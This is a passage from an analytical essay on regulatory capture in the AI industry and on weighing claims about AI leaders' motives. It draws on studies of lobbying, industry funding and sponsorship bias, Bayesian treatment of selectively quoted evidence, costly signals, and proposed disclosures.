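- They took the other 75 from Reuters. They searched Google News for three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained relevant words, chose 181 of these as relevant and credible, and sampled 75.

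Two people read each article separately and marked every mechanism they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the cases they couldn't settle. They ended up with 249 instances and found none in 11 articles, all from Reuters.

The low initial agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply consistently, though the discussions also caught simple mistakes, such as evidence one reader had missed. Results also differed greatly by source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the group had collected but only 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who collect articles about capture save the ones in which they notice it, and a news agency can't report private meetings it doesn't know about,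 so neither lobbying percentage is an estimate of how common lobbying is.

Birhane and colleagues write that they aren't trying to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still conclude by urging policymakers to treat the AI industry's power as an emergency, and the count of 249 instances can't support that by itself. An article in which a chief executive complains about unfair rules can add to the total even if the rules are unfair and nobody changes them. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, each instance would be a place to start looking for capture.

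The count is more useful as a description of arguments. About half the articles contained at least one argument that the researchers considered a justification for capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%). The argument that competitiveness should come before oversight appeared in 24% of the articles the group had collected, but only 8% of the Reuters articles. Such arguments serve corrosive capture and are nearly the opposite of the warnings Amodei and Altman are best known for.

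### What companies write to regulators

Before an American agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider written comments from the public. Some scholars fear *information capture*, in which companies supply so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was happening by examining 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

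The researchers found that, in comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than companies.

Companies were not unusual in citing their own work, which they did in about half of their comments. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations. But 64% of the companies' self-cited research had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

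Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone. This is good evidence about one channel, but companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and private meetings. Companies may also leave the detailed legal argument to trade associations, which often speak for them and cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate.

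A company may not need many citations to be persuasive. Earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. More recently, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the AI proposals they studied have not yet led to a rule.

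### Company money in universities

Officials who distrust a company's claims may turn to academics, but many academics have taken money from the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and published CVs of the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

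Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from at least one of these companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58%) had. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie.

The 52% figure leaves out 118 professors who published too little information to classify. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had company funding, to 73%, if all of them did. The broader measure also counts an internship twenty years ago the same as a large current grant. In a later study of 78,187 papers about language technology, Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues (2023) found that the industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, so the ties have probably become more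 common.

One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described standing with a small group at an AI ethics conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence. The expert asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had. The story suggests that experts without ties to the industry are hard to find, but also that such ties don't stop people from criticising it.

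Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can distort research even if companies don't intend to influence academics, because professors who need grants will tend to propose projects that a funder would like. They do not claim that companies have this intent, and say they could not prove it. Their figures show how many professors were exposed to this pressure, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, so the figures can't show how much the money changed those conclusions.

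Companies also argue that funding can bias their critics' research. Google once questioned research by a nonprofit called the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that, by making this objection, Google accepted that money can bias research. Scholars who study capture also have funders and commitments. Birhane's laboratory takes grants from several foundations, including Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, and its researchers say openly that they want to challenge corporate capture.

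### How much sponsorship changes drug trials

The effect of sponsorship is easier to measure in medicine, where companies and independent researchers often test similar treatments. In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the treatment 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results and 50 reached favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67.

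Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so careless science does not seem to explain the gap. Even when its trials are well run, a company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the gap may also be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

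The review is stronger evidence of sponsorship bias than anything yet available about AI, but it doesn't show which studies are biased. Even if sponsorship caused the whole gap, 50 of the 64 favourable sponsored studies would have been favourable without it. A reader who knows only that a company paid for a trial should trust it somewhat less, but would usually be wrong to assume that the funding changed the result.

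### From an industry to one executive

Inferring an AI leader's motives from such averages is harder still, because there are only a handful of leaders and no independent group to compare them with. Suppose a researcher proved that frontier labs had weakened a safety law. The labs' leaders might have wanted to protect their revenue, believed that the law would let a more reckless rival take the lead, or left the matter to their lobbyists. Each of these explanations would produce the same meetings, drafts and votes.

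Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires an industry to "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, but it leaves unclear what executives must know. If they must know that they are harming the public, then a leader who sincerely believes a lighter rule is better cannot be guilty of capture, however hard his company lobbies. If they only have to intend the policy change, a researcher can diagnose capture from the lobbying record, but that diagnosis would not show whether anyone acted in bad faith.

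By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, most of them unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawsuits and internal documents later established that the companies had privately accepted the link between smoking and cancer while they paid for research that cast doubt on it. The OpenAI papers made public so far in Musk's suit contain much less about what the company's leaders privately thought of the rules they lobbied over.

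## How to weigh a claim about a leader's hidden motives

Lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' private files, but most claims about AI leaders rest on much less evidence, such as a line from a journal, a resignation or an evasive interview. A reader can still judge these claims carefully by stating each one so that evidence could count against it, then asking how much more likely the available evidence is if that claim is true than if a rival claim is true.

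### A claim that could turn out to be false

"Greg Brockman is greedy" is almost impossible to test, because it doesn't specify what he would otherwise have done. A better claim includes the motive, the decision and what would have happened without the motive. For example, a critic could claim that Brockman wanted a for-profit company in 2017 mainly because he expected to own part of it, and that he would have kept OpenAI a nonprofit if he had not expected shares. The email in which he and Sutskever offered to give up equity is weak evidence against this claim, because Musk ended the talks and they never had to keep the offer.

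The word "mainly" can blur the difference between a sufficient motive and a necessary one. Suppose a founder wants to get rich and to beat Google, and either desire alone would have led him to start a company. Money was a sufficient motive but not a necessary one, because he would have started the company without the hope of getting rich. A critic who shows that money could have moved him hasn't yet shown that he would have acted differently without it.

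It also helps to decide in advance what would weaken the claim. Making a giving pledge and not making one can't both be evidence of greed, though a critic might dismiss a pledge as public relations and treat the lack of one as greed. If making a pledge raises the probability that a leader is greedy, not making one must lower it.

### What one line in a journal is worth

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true as it is if the rival hypothesis is true. The starting numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that money was a founder's main motive. In any month, a founder driven by money has a 5% chance of writing a private note about getting rich, while a founder driven by something else has a 2% chance, since most people think about money sometimes.

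If someone opens the journal at a random month and finds such a note, the ratio is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. The reader multiplies the starting odds of 30 to 70 by this ratio:

30 × 2.5 = 75, so the odds become 75 to 70, and 75 ÷ (75 + 70) = 52%.

Now suppose that opposing lawyers search five and a half years of the journal for the most damaging line. Over 66 months, 97% of the founders driven by money would have written at least one such note (1 − 0.95⁶⁶), but so would 74% of the others (1 − 0.98⁶⁶). The ratio drops to about 1.3:

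30 × 1.3 = 39, so the odds become 39 to 70, and 39 ÷ (39 + 70) = 36%.

The same note is much weaker evidence if someone went looking for it. If the lawyers had searched all 66 months and found nothing, the probability would have fallen from 30% to about 5%.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose those three flips before seeing any results, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 6%. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence, because the reported flips did come up heads.

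Brockman's line about reaching $1 billion came from a search of this kind. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's side had cherry-picked from hundreds of pages. But Brockman named a sum during the negotiation at issue, so the line is probably better evidence of his motives than a stray thought about money would be.

Musk's side also shortened a quotation in a way that changed its meaning. According to his court filing, he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller notes that OpenAI published, he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a company that would still be essentially philanthropic. OpenAI also selected its extracts, but it included Brockman's admission about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and a damaging statement deserves extra weight when the side it damages publishes it.

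A trial partly corrects for selective evidence, because each side has a reason to produce what the other leaves out. OpenAI had the whole journal but published no extract that answers the $1 billion line. That is weak evidence that no passage makes the line look better, since the company may have thought the line didn't matter to the legal claims.

The result also depends on the reader's starting belief. With a ratio of 2.5, someone who began at 10% would reach 22%, and someone who began at 60% would reach 79%. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes work by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who measure the strength of everyday arguments in this way and accept that reasonable people with different starting beliefs will reach different conclusions. Readers can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, so five newspapers that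 quote the same journal entry count as one piece.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

| Evidence, strongest first | Why it helps | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Private records made at the time | The writer had no public to persuade | Someone with a stake chose which lines to publish |
| Costly signals | They would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the stated belief | The sender may expect a bigger reward later |
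| Beliefs that predate the interest | A later stake can't have caused them | They may not cover the present decision |
| Comparison with similar people who have no stake | It shows whether people reach the same view without the reward | Truly similar people are hard to find |
| Testimony of former colleagues | They saw conduct that outsiders could not | Grudges, new employers and guesswork about motives |
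| Public statements | Outsiders can compare them with later conduct | Almost any motive would produce the same words |

This order is only a rule of thumb. A large, irreversible sacrifice is better evidence than an ambiguous diary entry.

### What a sacrifice can reveal

Leaders have a reason to say they put safety first whether or not they do. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek explains that people with a known incentive to bluff cannot credibly reveal their intentions just by stating them. They can do so through a *costly signal*, an action with drawbacks too great for someone who was bluffing to accept.

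Suppose that delaying a model would cost a lab $80 million in sales but bring in $50 million from customers who admire caution. A leader who cares only about money would release the model on time, because delaying would lose $30 million. A leader who would also pay $40 million for the extra safety would delay, because he values the delay at $10 million more than it costs. An observer could therefore tell the two apart by whether they delay. If those customers brought in $100 million instead, both leaders would delay, and the observer couldn't tell from their decisions which was which.

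CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that is expensive to break. The giving pledge by Anthropic's founders is an example, though a weak one because they can revoke it.
- *Sunk costs* are built into a commitment from the start. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna accepted one when they moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit.
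- *Installment costs* fall due later, like the continuing expense of admitting outside evaluators.
- *Reducible costs* come first but may pay for themselves over time, as an investment in more interpretable models might.

Sunk costs are usually the best evidence of motive, because whoever paid them can't recover them by changing their mind. A company might accept a cost it can reduce later simply because it expects a profit.

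Helen Toner co-wrote the CSET study in 2023 while she was on OpenAI's board. It praised Anthropic for holding back an early version of Claude, and *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her about its treatment of OpenAI. Anthropic had that version in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so the company may have given up first place in an enormous market by holding it back. Because nobody knew then how popular chatbots would become, the delay is weaker evidence of principle than the size of that market suggests.

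A costly signal can also fail if the later prize is big enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that an aggressive government might make large sacrifices now, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then break its word. The same reasoning applies to a company. If a leader thinks a good reputation adds five percentage points to his chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion to him, that reputation is worth $50 billion to him. He would give up a few billion for it whatever he meant to do with the prize. Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is therefore better evidence against a desire for quick revenue than against a desire for power.

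Patell and Guest also note that both leaders and their aims change. A sincere sacrifice in 2026 is weaker evidence of what the same leader will want in 2030 than of what they want now. They suggest that a government could address both problems with *foreclosure guarantees*, their term for actions that make the tempting choice difficult or impossible. For a lab, that might mean giving an independent body the power to veto releases, with no way for the leader to revoke that power. Brockman and Sutskever's offer to make themselves easy to fire was a small step in this direction.

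### Early beliefs, peers and former colleagues

Amodei's Anthropic shares can't explain why he feared AI in 2013, before the company existed. But a financial stake can keep someone from revising a belief they already held, so early conviction is better evidence of how a belief began than of why the person still holds it.

Ideally, we would test whether a stake matters by comparing leaders with people who know as much but have nothing to gain. A lab's own researchers come closest in knowledge. Brookings' *Researchers United?* argues that they often have less ego at stake than their bosses and less incentive to maximise the share price, but it also reports that standout researchers receive packages of $5 million or more a year. Its author, a venture capitalist who invests in AI and praises researchers for leaving to found start-ups, may have an interest in the argument too. Academics have less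 money at stake but usually can't see unreleased models. If academics and the labs' researchers agree about a danger, that is more persuasive than agreement within either group alone.

Former colleagues can have mixed interests as well. In April 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported a declaration by Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about his role in agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI did not respond directly to that accusation, though Altman had earlier said he did not know about the clause threatening former employees' shares.

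Markov's job gave him a possible reason to hurt OpenAI. But much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes it harder to explain his declaration as self-interest. He could testify to what Altman told employees, but his claim that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealists was an inference about motive, so readers should weigh it separately.

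The colleagues who speak are also a selected group. People who left on good terms have little reason to file declarations, while some who left unhappy may have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

Public statements deserve the least weight because a sincere leader and a cynical one would give many of the same speeches. Comparing the statements with conduct makes them more useful. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies, concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That mismatch is a good reason to discount the messages, but it could come from investor pressure, a change of mind or insincerity.

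### Why a motive does not refute an argument

A leader's opinion may be right even if money shaped it. Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis described a common version, which he called *Bulverism*, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains what led him to the error. Lewis named it after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

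Lewis advised checking the argument first. If a man says he has a large bank balance, it makes sense to ask whether wishful thinking misled him only after going through his figures and finding them wrong. Amodei's argument for joining the AI race can be checked the same way. Its premises are that AI is coming anyway and that a careful lab makes it safer. Anyone can question these premises, but his shares don't make either of them false.

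Outsiders can't always check the figures, though. If a chief executive says that an unreleased model passed its safety tests, most people have only his word for it. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* explains that testimony can't be judged apart from the witness in the way that an argument can be judged apart from the person making it. Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad reasoning, also accepts that it is fair to point out what a witness stands to gain.

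In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher Hitchcock goes further and argues that real accusations of bias are seldom fallacies. He describes a climate scientist who told an audience that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock questioned him, the scientist agreed that he meant this as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully. An accusation of bias is reasonable as a warning of this kind, but a listener who took it as a refutation would still be making Bulver's mistake.

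How much to discount a leader's claim depends on what the leader would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose an executive would call a model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous, and would otherwise warn people about it. If a reader starts out thinking the model is 50% likely to be safe, the executive's reassurance should raise that to only 54%. A warning should raise the probability of danger from 50% to 80%, because the executive would warn about 20% of dangerous models but only 5% of safe ones. If warnings also helped sell the product, the executive would give more of them about safe models, and each warning would be weaker evidence.

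### Testing the accusers

OpenAI attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy, regret at leaving and a wish to derail a competitor. This is also a claim about hidden motives, and OpenAI has a stake in the answer. A testable version is that Musk would not have sued if he had not owned a rival. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, but Musk first sued in 2024, the year after he founded xAI. That delay is more likely if he was motivated by rivalry than if he objected only to the change of structure. However, ChatGPT had greatly increased the sums involved by then, which could have angered a sincere donor too. Brockman wrote the journal whatever Musk's motives were, so those motives matter only to how Musk's lawyers selected and presented passages from it.

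Some critics earn their living by warning about AI. Yudkowsky's research institute has paid him about $600,000 a year, and participants in an online debate argued that its donations would stop if he declared AI safe. He replied that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already sharply changed the institute's mission twice. He was warning about AI long before he earned that much, and anyone who accepts Amodei's early fears as sincere should accept Yudkowsky's for the same reason.

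The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so it may have reason to grade AI companies harshly, and none scored above a C+. But it left the grading to outside experts and published the evidence they used, so readers can check whether the grades seem fair.

Playing down the dangers of AI can be profitable too. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies and Jensen Huang sells them chips, but their interests don't prove them wrong. A co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate work, admits he stands to profit from AI far more than Yudkowsky does from warnings. He says he began publishing his doubts about AI risk in 2023, before he planned to start an AI company. His early doubts deserve the same credit as Amodei's early fears, but neither helps much in deciding which man is right about AI.

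Readers can check their own fairness by swapping the names. If a private note about getting rich would seem damning from Altman but harmless from Yudkowsky, or the reverse, readers should be able to point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

### Disclosures that would help

Outsiders have to guess at many of these probabilities because they lack basic facts about the leaders' finances and decisions. Each lab could publish a dated list of its leaders' outside holdings, including stakes in suppliers and customers, and record which decisions each leader stayed out of because of them. The record of decisions matters because advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict, while a leader who takes no part in a deal can't steer it towards his own investments.

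Donors who pledge to give money away could state when they will give it, who will receive it, whether they can revoke the pledge, and who will vote the shares in the meantime. If they also published yearly accounts of completed gifts, outsiders could tell the money already given from the money only promised.

Board minutes could show which test results the directors saw before a release and whether anyone objected. But if the company published the minutes in full, directors may write them for the public, which would make them little better than public statements. The company could instead let an independent reviewer read the private minutes and report whether they match what it told the public. Directors who expect such a review might also reason with less bias, as the mock jurors in Kunda's article did.

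Staff also need to be able to speak without losing their savings. The Future of Life Institute assesses whether companies publish their whistleblowing policies, how good the policies are, and how companies have treated people who raised concerns. Its reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable written policy but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir. Meta called the book false and defamatory.

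Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, which included 16 questions about whistleblowing. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began. This secrecy makes an absence of complaints hard to interpret. If 90% of worried employees would stay quiet for fear of losing their shares, a lab with ten worried employees would have a 35% chance of producing no public complaint.
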